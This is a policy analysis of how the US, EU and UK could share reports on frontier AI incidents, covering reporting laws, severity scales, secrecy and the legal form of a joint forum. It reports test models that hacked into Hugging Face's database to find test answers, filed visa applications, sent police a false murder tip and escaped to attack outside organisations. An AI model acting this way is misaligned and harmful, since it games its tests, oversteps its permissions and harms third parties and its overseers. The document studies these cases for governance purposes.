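The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report incidents. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. The act sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice does. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

| Rule | Who reports | What counts | To whom | First report due |
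|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter | The same, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of model weights | The same | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest |
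| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Tampering with or theft of weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Nearly the same as in California | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
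| US task force's demand of 9 October 2026 | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models", with no definition | Federal government and those affected | "Immediately" |

The deadlines also run from different moments. Under the code, the deadline runs from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved in an incident. In California it runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York from when the developer determines that one has occurred. Signatories of the code must then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

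California's definition is by far the narrowest. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If spies stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report the theft to the EU within five days but might never have to report it to California.

The federal demand is the broadest and has the weakest legal basis. It followed Anthropic's discovery in late September that its models had misused government and other systems. One test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website in May and August, and police in Philadelphia said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the company told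 the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the task force's leaders declared that notification was "not optional", but they cited no statute and did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to notify. They referred instead to a memorandum that AI executives had signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding", according to Stan.

The task force has since been turning this demand into a system. Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary, is leading the work and in November described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). In July, Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. A House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies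 to be able to shut down their models and to report each use of that ability to the Department of Homeland Security, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) explains. Until one of these bills becomes law, a European official cannot assume that the U.S. government knows about an incident at an American company.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July Hugging Face, an American company with French founders and a large office in Paris, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems earlier that week. The company did not know whose agent it was. It said the agent had accessed limited internal datasets and some credentials, and that it was still checking the effects on customers (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

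OpenAI identified the agents as its own five days later. In its notice of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and had reduced their refusals for the test. The models looked for the test's answers and found them in Hugging Face's production database. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity itself, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion by the time the team contacted it. The notice gives no date for either the discovery or the contact.

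Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July the exact date of the attack was still secret and executives elsewhere in the industry were pressing OpenAI for details. Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July. Another Fortune article (2026) used it to date the attack to 9 to 13 July and count 17,600 actions by the models, most of which failed. Hugging Face later corrected the duration and, on 30 July, its account of the part other organisations played. OpenAI and two independent research groups published their reports on 26 August, almost seven weeks after the attack began. OpenAI still left some questions open, according to Forlini (2026).

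It is not publicly known when any government learned of the incident. OpenAI's notice, including its updates to 29 July, describes work with outside advisers, two research groups and the company's own safety committee, but does not mention telling any public authority. OpenAI may still have told one, since companies can brief governments privately and reports to the AI Office are confidential.

OpenAI's clearest duty to report was in Europe, but even that is open to argument. The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cyberattack involving one of their models. OpenAI knew by 21 July at the latest that its models were responsible, so a report would have been due by 26 July, or earlier if its security team had made the connection sooner. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and the prototype was never put on the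 market. The exemption would have been harder to use for Sol, because the US government had cleared GPT-5.6 for general release on 8 July, the day before the attack began by Fortune's dating. The Commission could not yet have fined OpenAI, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

In the United States, OpenAI may have had no duty to report. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of the definition of an incident in California's SB 53. The incident could still qualify if the models deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, and it is debatable whether a test of hacking ability counts as one. New York's law was not yet in force, and the federal task force did not exist.

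Hugging Face, as the victim, had its own reporting duties. If the intruders reached Europeans' personal data, it had 72 hours under EU data protection law to tell a national regulator. A separate EU directive on network security requires many digital service providers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Hugging Face's reports would therefore have gone to data protection and cybersecurity authorities, while any report from OpenAI would have gone to the AI Office. For five days after the public announcement, nobody outside the companies could have connected their reports.

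### The cryptographic weaknesses

In the second case, which involved no attack, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were testing unreleased models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind the encryption that protects the internet. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies wrote that they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and saw no immediate threat to the public.

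The US government's announcement of the discoveries three days earlier had been confusing. In one notice, three federal bodies including the NSA said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. In another, the NSA alone called the same discoveries a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that investors were alarmed, and that by the weekend officials and the companies were coordinating their statements to calm people down.

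The UK was better informed than most. After a briefing from the US, its cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). Neither the companies' statement nor that week's press coverage mentions a briefing for ENISA or the Commission. The EU bodies may have received one in confidence, or they may have learned of the discovery from the public announcement on 2 December.

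None of the reporting rules clearly covers a mathematical discovery by a model doing what its testers asked. The AI Act and the state laws apply to harm or, in one instance, to a model that deceives its developer. The task force could call the discovery an incident, but only because it has not defined the word. The companies could therefore choose whom to tell, and they told their own government.

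Europeans needed the information as much as Americans did. EU member states agreed in 2025 to move their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 to encryption that quantum computers cannot break. The new encryption also avoids the weaknesses that the models found. OpenAI and Anthropic, who know exactly what is wrong with the old methods, intend to finish their own move in the first half of 2027. To decide whether 2030 is still soon enough, a ministry in Madrid needs someone who has seen the secret mathematics to tell it how urgent the problem is, but it doesn't need the mathematics itself. The companies pointed out that American labs are not the only ones doing research, so somebody else may find the same weaknesses before the ministry has replaced any of its old encryption.

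### Contacts who answer at night

A forum's incident function would start with duty desks, because a named official may be away when an incident happens. Each desk would have to answer within an hour at any time of day and have the authority to wake someone senior. Police work offers a precedent. Countries that have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, including the US, the UK and nearly all EU members, keep a contact point open around the clock. But those contacts exist to preserve evidence for criminal cases, so they are the wrong people to call with a warning that a company gave in confidence.

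In the US, whoever receives companies' reports under Michael's new system should run the desk. In the EU, the AI Office would receive developers' reports, while ENISA already works with the national teams that respond to cyberattacks, so the two would need to share a desk or at least a phone number. The UK could use its National Cyber Security Centre, with the AI Security Institute on call. The US government evidently doesn't object to such a channel, since it has announced one with China for AI incidents. The existing arrangement between ENISA and CISA would not be enough, because it includes no duty to warn.

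### How serious is it?

The desks could not pass on every incident. *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking into tens of thousands of possible security incidents by late September. Most of these were presumably trivial, and staff who received reports of them all would soon stop reading them.

Nuclear regulators solved a similar problem with the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7 and lets a government tell other countries how serious an event is before anyone understands the details. A similar scale for AI could have fewer levels.

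| Level | Effects outside the developer | When the other side hears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None, or a nuisance | In a monthly summary | A test model files visa applications |
| 2 | Harm to one or a few organisations in one country | Within 72 hours | A model breaks into a local business |
| 3 | Harm to a service that people use on both sides of the Atlantic | Within 24 hours | The break-in at Hugging Face |
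| 4 | Deaths, or failure of essential services | By telephone within two hours | A model shuts down part of a power grid |

Each event would need two scores, one for the harm so far and one for the harm that could follow. The two American notices of 2 December were probably both right. One reported that little was happening at the time, and the other described what the weaknesses might allow. The desks could have put both points in a single line by scoring present harm at 1 and possible harm at 4. The present score would normally set the deadline. For a discovery like this one, the other side would be told at least 24 hours before any public announcement, but there would be no need to call Brussels overnight.

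An incident's score would change as people learned more about it. On 16 July, Hugging Face's incident might have looked like a 2. It became a 3 no later than when OpenAI disclosed that a frontier developer's models had caused it and had also got into accounts at four other online services.

### A short first notice

Officials usually delay a warning because they want to be sure of it, so the first notice should require only a few details: what kind of event it is, whether it is still going on, both scores, which countries may be affected, what recipients should do now, and when the next message will come. Officials could answer "unknown" to most of these and would not have to name the company. The EU directive on network security works in much the same way, requiring a brief early warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final one within a month.

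The deadlines in the table would run from the moment a government learns of the event, since it can't report what it doesn't know. This is a weakness because, as Constantin notes, AI companies disclosed several of this year's incidents weeks or months late, and a few only after outside researchers had found them. A forum could at least press both sides to set the same reporting deadline for companies. Five days for a serious cyberattack, as in the EU's code, would be a reasonable starting point for Michael's standards.

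Hugging Face's first notice is a good model. The company published it within days of the attack, kept it short, and admitted what it did not yet know. It later had to correct parts of its fuller account, but this did little harm. A forum should expect honest mistakes in first notices and never hold them against the sender. Otherwise, the sender's lawyers will take a week to approve the next notice.

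### Who else may see it

Cyber defenders already use the Traffic Light Protocol to label messages by how widely they may be shared. Only the people addressed may see a message marked red. They may share an amber message inside their organisation and with clients who need it, and a green one with the wider security community. Anyone may publish a message marked clear. American and European agencies both use the protocol, so a forum could adopt it quickly.

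The first notice would normally be marked amber, so the Commission's desk could warn the French cyber agency about Hugging Face, and the agency could warn a French ministry that stored models there. The cryptographic notice would have been marked red and limited to two or three people in each government, because a hint about which algorithm was weak could help attackers and would be worth a great deal to anyone trading bitcoin. A red marking should have an expiry date, because otherwise the sender has no reason to loosen it.

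Current law on both sides makes it harder to share incident reports. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but does not mention foreign governments. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only if it has an arrangement with them that adequately protects the information. A forum would need to conclude that arrangement before the first emergency. Until then, the desks could still exchange notices without confidential company information, which is another reason to keep the first notice short.

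### Working on the problem together

Once the warning goes out, technical staff would have to find out what the model did and whether it is still doing it. In July the two companies did this themselves, with help from the security firm CrowdStrike. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute could have contributed their knowledge of how frontier models behave in hacking tests, and European cyber agencies could have searched their own networks for the same traces. OpenAI identified the four other affected services from its own records and told their owners directly. Any victim it missed would have had no way to know what to look for.

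Joint work depends on preparations made before an incident. Developers would have to preserve their logs and a copy of the model involved. OpenAI put its prototype into encrypted storage and restricted access to it, but investigators from two continents might each want to see it run. Defenders also need AI tools that will not refuse to examine hostile code. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack using open models, which it could run itself, and OpenAI gave it access to more capable restricted models only afterwards. A forum could ask developers to agree in advance on emergency access for victims, including European ones, so that a hospital in Porto, for example, would not have to apply for access while its systems were down.

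### Reviews and exercises

For incidents at level 3 or 4, the forum would commission a review within 60 days of the end of the incident, the deadline for final reports under the EU code. Aviation is the best model for these reviews. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, investigators examine accidents solely to prevent others, not to assign blame. The country where the plane was built may send someone to take part, even if the crash happened elsewhere. In the same way, a review of an American model's attack on a European company should include people from both sides. The research groups METR and Redwood Research examined the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, at OpenAI's invitation and on published terms. That is better than leaving the company to examine itself, but it still lets the company decide whether to have an outside review.

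Exercises would show whether any of this worked. The easiest to run is an unannounced call at an awkward hour, every month or so, to check that someone at the other desk answers and knows what an amber notice is. Twice a year the desks could play through a longer case. The Hugging Face break-in would be a good first one, with the victim moved to Lyon and the developer unsure for two days whether its own model was responsible. In the next, the American players could receive a discovery like December's and have to decide what to tell the Europeans, and when. They would probably find that decision harder than any technical problem, so it is much better to argue about it first over an imaginary algorithm.

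### Why a company or a government might stay silent

The differences in definition would cause trouble even with a shared scale. A developer's lawyers will follow the law that applies to them rather than the forum's scale, so a theft of weights that does not count as a critical incident in California might never be reported to the American desk. The forum could not change these laws, but it could publish a list of events its members want to hear about regardless, such as stolen weights, a model operating outside its developer's control, and a discovery that weakens security worldwide. The list would make clear to companies that governments want these reports, but it would not create a legal duty to provide them.

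Company secrecy is harder to deal with. In July OpenAI could not explain the incident without revealing a model that the public did not know about. Another developer might prefer to describe an "unidentified agent" for as long as possible. Leaving the company's name out of a notice would give little protection because there are so few frontier developers. Governments have secrets too. If the NSA learned from a model how to break an encryption method that foreign armies use, it would have an obvious reason not to tell 27 governments.

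Fear of legal consequences is probably the greatest obstacle to reporting. The task force told companies in the same statement to report immediately and to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. A lawyer would conclude that the report may become evidence. Members of the task force seem to recognize this problem for victims, at least, because at their November meeting they discussed how banks, energy companies and emergency services could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Constantin notes that a 2015 law protecting American companies that share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. Faegre Drinker had advised companies in September that its expiry could change the risk of reporting voluntarily. In Europe, the AI Office receives incident reports and also helps decide whether to investigate the companies that send them, and the Commission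 is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

A forum cannot grant immunity, but its members could promise that a desk would not hand a notice to prosecutors or regulators without the sender's consent, and that reviews would not name individual employees. This would protect the notice itself, though an investigator could still demand the facts in it from the company by other means. That might be enough for an engineer who wants to warn people on the first night of an incident, but a general counsel worried about a lawsuit would want considerably more protection.

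## Membership, legal form and secrecy

The founders of a forum would need to decide who attends before they could settle much else, because the choice of members limits what they can sign and which secrets they can share. For example, a promise to keep a company's first notice away from prosecutors is reliable only if the official who makes it has the authority to keep it. In Europe that authority is spread across the EU institutions and 28 governments, and in Washington across several offices that have acted separately on frontier models.

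### Who speaks for the EU

Under the EU treaties, the Commission represents the EU abroad except in foreign and security policy, where the High Representative, who heads the EEAS, represents it. Both carry out policy made by the Council of the EU, which consists of ministers from the 27 governments. Each member state remains responsible for its own national security. One incident can involve all of these. If Russian hackers obtained a restricted model, the Commission would question the developer under the AI Act, the Council of the EU would decide on any sanctions, and French and German intelligence services would hunt for the hackers without having to tell the EU institutions what they found.

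The simplest choice is for the Commission alone to represent the EU. The AI research arrangement of January 2023 at first included only the Commission and the White House (Carrier Management, 2023). A group this small can meet at short notice and keep a secret. It would work well for testing and for orders under the AI Act. But the Commission cannot grant export licences and has little intelligence to share, and Washington would probably want those most.

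Adding all 27 governments would fill that gap but make the meetings very large. The Trade and Technology Council's export-control group brought in national licensing officials, a workable compromise that a forum could extend. The Commission would hold the permanent seat, with licensing authorities joining it for export rules and national cyber agencies for incidents. Any member state could attend these sessions, and all would receive the notes. Inviting only France, Germany and the Netherlands would be quicker, but the 17 states that Washington put in a lower tier for chips would have good reason to object to being ranked below other member states again.

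### The British seat and the American chair

The UK should be an equal member for testing, incidents and notice of cut-offs. Its institute has more experience of frontier models than the AI Office, and the June order affected both British and EU users. The British government can also sign agreements without consulting 27 other governments. It has an AI safety agreement with Singapore, separate from the EU's, according to the Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance*.

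The EU may dislike giving one country the same standing as its 27 members. It may also suspect the UK of seeking a private exemption, as Downing Street sought in June. A rule that the Commission and the UK receive every notice at the same time would ease that suspicion. The UK could stay out of discussions between the Commission and the US about enforcing the AI Act.

Which agency leads for the United States affects openness as well as power. The State Department must send Congress the text of every significant non-binding arrangement and publish most of these texts. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) explains that this duty does not cover texts concluded under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Congress would probably see the forum's founding text if Commerce signed it, but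 the text could remain secret if the NSA or the director of national intelligence signed instead.

Commerce has to attend, because it issues the licences and runs CAISI. But a promise from Commerce alone would not have protected the British testers in September, when the request to withhold models came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. The Super Intelligence Force has more senior members than either, but its deadline is short and it may not exist next summer. The National Cyber Director is probably the best chair, because Congress created the office and the next president will inherit it. Commerce could provide the deputy chair and most of the staff.

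### Developers and independent experts

Developers know the most about the models but would also gain the most from hearing what regulators plan, so they should be able to comment without being members. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* was written on this basis. Industry experts could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto, and the other contributors were free to ignore their comments. A forum could add a duty to answer developers' comments in writing. Developers would leave the room before officials discussed a rival's security flaw or a coming order.

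The AI Office's existing expert forum would be a poor source of independent advice. According to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for Expert Forum on Frontier AI* (2026), it brings together mainly European developers, investors and industrial firms to improve the EU's competitiveness and sovereignty. American officials would hardly regard it as neutral. A better panel would consist of a few scientists whom all three sides accept and who disclose their funding sources.

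### Letters, memoranda and treaties

The members could found a forum with any of four kinds of text.

| Text | Speed | Force | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency memorandum | Quickest if it stays technical, because a senior official can sign it | No legal duty; covers only what the agencies control | Either agency can stop |
| Non-binding exchange of letters between governments | Quick in Washington; needs the approval of the Council of the EU | No legal duty, but can speak for a whole government | Either side can stop, at some political cost |
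| US executive agreement | State Department review, usually about 30 days; full treaty procedure in the EU | Binding under international law | The president can usually end it alone, after any agreed notice |
| Treaty | Needs two-thirds of the US Senate; full treaty procedure in the EU | Binding under international law | After any agreed notice; lawyers dispute whether the president can leave alone |

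The names in the first column do not determine whether a document is binding. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), an exchange of letters or an agency memorandum is binding if both sides intend it to be and its terms are significant and specific enough. Subjects that can be significant enough include continuing cooperation in which governments exchange information, which is much of what a forum would do. Its founders would have to state plainly that they did not intend to create legal duties.

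An executive agreement is attractive in Washington because it does not need Senate approval. It saves no time in Brussels, where EU law treats it as a treaty. The Council of the EU must authorise the talks, the signature and the conclusion, and it usually also needs the European Parliament's consent or opinion. The EU-US agreement on classified information took about four years from its first mandate in 2003. Non-binding texts can also be slow. Officials took more than two and a half years to write a set of voluntary guidelines on regulation, which later led to a court case.

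A binding text would give Europeans less protection than they might expect. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, a study for the US Congress, found general agreement that a president who can make an executive agreement alone can also end it alone. The same is true of non-binding commitments. Governments also use non-binding texts for important matters. On 17 June 2026, the United States signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran that the State Department classed as non-binding. The exchange of letters is the best of the four for a forum that has to start soon.

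### What the Commission may sign

Governments have twice challenged the Commission in the EU's highest court for agreeing a text of this kind with a foreign country. The earlier case, C-233/02, concerned those voluntary guidelines. Officials from the Commission, the US Trade Representative's office and the Commerce Department had set out how each side's regulators would consult the other while drafting technical rules for products. Nobody signed the guidelines, but France argued that they were detailed enough to be binding and that only the Council of the EU could conclude them.

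The judges of the Court of Justice of the European Communities disagreed in *France v Commission* (2004), holding that the intention of the two sides decides whether a text is binding. Under their text, regulators would apply the guidelines "on a voluntary basis", and the Commission had insisted on this throughout the talks. But the judges did not accept that the Commission may agree a text merely because it is non-binding. They left open the question of who must approve such texts, because France had not asked it.

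The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that question twelve years later in *Council v Commission* (C-660/13, 2016). Switzerland had offered 45 million francs to Croatia, which had just joined the EU. The Council of the EU had asked the Commission to hold the talks, and in November 2013 two commissioners signed the resulting text without returning for approval. Everyone agreed that the text was non-binding, but the Council sued, with the support of ten member states, and won. The judges reasoned that someone must decide whether a finished text serves the EU's interests, and that its contents can't be known when talks begin, so permission to negotiate does not include permission to sign. They annulled the decision to sign but, to protect relations with Switzerland, left the arrangement in force while the EU replaced that decision.

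Lawyers for the winning side read the judgment broadly, concluding in the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2016) that ministers must also authorise the start of any talks. That conclusion is less certain, because the judges had ruled only on the signature. The lawyers added that presenting a text as the work of a single department makes no difference if its content involves the whole EU. The European Union's *Reply to the questionnaire on “the practice of States and international organisations”* (2024), written for a Council of Europe survey, describes a procedure in which ministers endorse a text before the Commission signs it.

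That reply also describes an easier route. EU institutions and agencies can conclude "administrative arrangements", signed by a senior official, on matters within their own administrative powers. The AI Office and its parent department made one with Singapore's AI safety institute in November 2024, according to the Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety*. This route would easily cover a plan to compare test methods with CAISI, but not a promise to warn Washington before restricting an American model, because that promise would commit the EU to a policy. If the AI Office signed it as an administrative arrangement, it would risk a third lawsuit.

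A text meant to be non-binding has to be worded that way. In such texts, EU lawyers avoid numbered articles, words such as "shall" and "agree", and clauses on entry into force, termination or voting. In comments to the UN's International Law Commission, the United States cited similar advice to write "will" instead of "shall". Drafters of a forum's text would therefore write that the Commerce Department "intends to inform" its partners 72 hours before a cut-off.

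### Classified information

If the NSA wanted to send Brussels a secret paper explaining why the Commerce Department was about to restrict a model, the Council of the European Union's *Agreement between the European Union and the government of the United States* (2007) would apply. The paper would normally go to the Council's registry, which would forward it to the member states and the Commission. If the matter was sensitive and operational needs required it, the Americans could address the paper to named officials only. Anyone who reads such a paper needs an official reason, whatever their rank. From the level "Confidential" upwards, they also need a security clearance. Each person's home government carries out the investigation for it, so an Estonian at the AI Office would depend on the authorities in Tallinn.

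The recipients may not pass the paper on, or use it for another purpose, without written American approval. This would cause trouble in a forum, because in the agreement "the EU" means only the Commission, the High Representative, and the Council of the EU with its secretariat. The AI Office is covered as part of the Commission, but ENISA, a separate agency, is not. The UK is not covered either, and has its own agreements with Washington and with the EU. The Commission would need written American approval before showing the paper to ENISA or the UK.

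The Secretaries of State and Defense and the director of national intelligence, not Commerce, oversee the agreement for the United States. European diplomats who want a secret released would therefore have a second reason to know the director, Jay Clayton, who in that role also heads the Super Intelligence Force.

Urgent messages should contain no secrets. A notice of a cut-off usually doesn't need to be classified, and the evidence can be sent through the registry on the next working day. Security investigations can take months, so each side should clear a small group of officials, and one or two of the outside scientists, before the first emergency. The scientists would count as contractors under the agreement, so they would need both a clearance and American consent to see an American paper.

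### Trade secrets and parliaments

The 2007 agreement protects a company's trade secrets only in documents that a government has classified. A tester's report on a weak filter could be very valuable to a rival even if it isn't classified. However, the agreement lets the two sides make further agreements, and a text from the Council of the European Union shows that they have done so for the launch of satellites for Galileo, Europe's navigation system. A similar agreement for frontier models could cover unclassified company information and include ENISA and the UK. Because it would be binding, it would take a long time to negotiate. Until it was in place, testers would have to rely on each developer's consent.

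Some legislators would learn much more about the forum than others. The State Department reports to congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees every month, with classified material in a separate annex, and publishes texts at least every 120 days. The senior minority member of either committee can also demand a text. In April 2025 the Senate committee's senior minority member asked for the administration's arrangements with El Salvador on detaining deported people, and the department handed over diplomatic notes the following month.

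The European Parliament, by contrast, has no role in approving non-binding texts, although anyone can request them under the EU's rules on access to documents. One of its members might therefore first read the forum's founding text on an American website. The UK government must lay treaties before Parliament, but not non-binding arrangements. Leaving parliaments out could draw complaints, as it did in 2007, when the civil liberties group Statewatch objected in *EU USA agreement on the exchange of classified information* that neither the European Parliament nor national parliaments had any say in that agreement.

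The members could avoid most of this resentment by publishing the founding text, the membership, the agenda headings and, once a year, the number of notices given and missed. They would withhold evidence and company names, and brief the relevant committees in private. American officials also have a small incentive to be open, because they usually do not have to report a senior meeting to Congress separately if they publish its general outcome within 30 days.

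### Agenda, decisions and money

Any member should be able to put an item on the agenda, and no other member should be able to remove it. The June order would never have been discussed in a forum where the Americans could remove it from the agenda. Each meeting should also begin with a list of promises not yet kept. The Trade and Technology Council's repository of AI metrics disappeared from its statements without anyone having to explain why, and such a list would have made that harder.

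Voting would be a bad idea because it could make the text look binding and because no American official would accept being outvoted on an export control. Consensus suits joint products such as a test method or a security advisory, but on disputes it would produce either no statement or one vague enough for everyone to sign. It would be more useful to record each side's view, who will act on it and by when, so that each side knows whom to follow up with and neither has to concede anything. For example, the forum might record that the Commission wants ENISA's access to cover successor models, that Commerce disagrees, and that the National Cyber Director will reply by 1 March.

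A non-binding exchange of letters could not set up a joint budget, because the EU defines a non-binding instrument as one with no financial implications for either side. Each side would pay its own costs, as under the agreement on classified information. Two career officials in each of Washington, Brussels and London could serve as the secretariat, keeping the contact list and notes and tracking deadlines. An independent secretariat with its own staff and building would need a binding agreement and would probably be slow to start work.

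Surviving a change of government is harder, though requiring notice before withdrawal can help. When Congress allowed the United States to join the World Health Organization in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice. Mulligan recounts that the first Trump administration gave notice in 2020 and that President Biden withdrew it before the year was up. But Trump gave notice again in 2025, and the country left in January 2026. A forum founded by exchange of letters would lack even this protection, because a termination clause is one of the features that make a text look binding.

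The forum would have to rely on habit instead. Career officials could chair the working meetings and set the date of the next meeting before each one ends. Congress could also require CAISI by law to take part and to report on the results every year. A hostile president could still keep the meetings from doing anything substantive, but would find it harder to let them lapse unnoticed, as the Trade and Technology Council did after the 2024 election.

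### An agency network or a ministerial council

These choices combine into two main designs.

| | Agency network | Ministerial council with working groups |
|---|---|---|
| Members | CAISI, the AI Office, the UK AI Security Institute, ENISA and national cyber agencies | The National Cyber Director and Commerce Secretary, a Commission vice-president and a British minister; officials in the groups |
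| Founding text | Memoranda and administrative arrangements | Non-binding exchange of letters, approved by the Council of the EU |
| What it could promise | Shared test methods, some results, incident notices | All of that, plus notice of cut-offs and terms of access |
| Meetings | Monthly, mostly by video | Ministers once a year, groups every month or two |
| Reporting to Congress | Perhaps none, if the work is purely technical | Probably required |
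| Likeliest way to fail | A more powerful office overrules it | Ministers stop coming |

The network could start within months, and its members already do the work every day. It would also attract little political attention, which is an advantage while Washington and Brussels disagree about regulation. But it would lack power, since nobody in it could have issued a licence or delayed the letter on 12 June. The White House could also silence the network, just as it told CAISI to pause its public reports.

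A ministerial council could agree on the notice rule because its members would include the people who sign export letters. It would also let smaller member states take part through the Council of the EU. But it would take longer to set up, produce unnecessary joint statements, and depend on ministers who may have other priorities. Either side could also easily target it to show displeasure.

The EU already combines the two designs in its partnership with Singapore. Ministers have met in a digital partnership council since February 2023 and have since reaffirmed their support for the arrangement between the AI agencies, according to the Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *European Union Singapore Digital Partnership enters new phase with refreshed priorities*. That partnership has faced fewer difficulties than a transatlantic one would, because Singapore has no frontier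 models to withhold from the EU.

The agencies should join the transatlantic forum before the ministers do, because they can begin without waiting for Trump and von der Leyen to agree on anything. This would reverse the order followed with Singapore, where the ministers came first. The notice rule would have to wait until the ministers join. The agencies' memoranda should then remain separate from the ministers' text, so that testing can continue if the ministers stop meeting.

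## Keeping law enforcement and trade disputes apart

Henna Virkkunen would be the obvious commissioner to sit on a ministerial council on frontier AI, because she has called for cooperation with Washington since the June suspension. She is also responsible for the AI Office, which supervises the American companies that build most of the models. In October it questioned two of those companies about break-ins by their agents. If she asked an American minister about a model's safeguards, the company's lawyers would wonder whether the AI Office might use the answer in a case against the company.

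The EU cannot solve this by sending another body, because Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The US Commerce Department has a similar conflict. Its testing center, CAISI, tests models with developers' consent, while Secretary Lutnick threatened a developer with criminal penalties in his June letter.

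### From a questionnaire to a fine

A case can begin with a request for information. The Commission sent its first requests under the act to more than 30 AI providers on 1 September, mostly about safety and copyright, according to *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* (Stan, 2026). If the answers are not enough, the Commission can run its own evaluation of a model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are evaluating a model ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would let it watch the tests. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents technology companies, had asked for "significant improvements" to the draft.

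Under Article 93 of the act, the Commission can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may talk to the developer first. If the developer offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and take no further action.

*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company can be fined even for a negligent breach, and also for giving a misleading answer or refusing access to a model. Before any fine, the company sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages. The EU's highest court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

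In an emergency the Commission can act much faster. If it sees an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This power is the nearest European equivalent of the June letter, and American officials would want advance notice of its use for the same reasons that Europeans wanted advance notice of the letter.

The powers have one large gap, because the AI Office gets its full powers over models already on the market before August 2025 only in August 2027, as PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains.

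### The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The cases concern the Hugging Face break-in and tests in which an Anthropic model reached the internet and attacked three outside organisations. Among other things, the Commission wanted to know whether any victims were in the EU.

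Both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A developer deciding whether to tell a forum about a problem would remember that.

The investigations may fail because the act exempts research and testing before release, as the European Commission confirms on its website. Some lawyers argue that the act therefore does not cover either company's tests. But people familiar with the investigations told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

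*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, offers a way to sort these arguments. On this reading, the act covers a model once its developer starts using it inside the company, unless the model was built solely for scientific research. Testing before that point is probably outside the act. But the developer of a covered model must also manage serious risks throughout the model's life, including during development before release.

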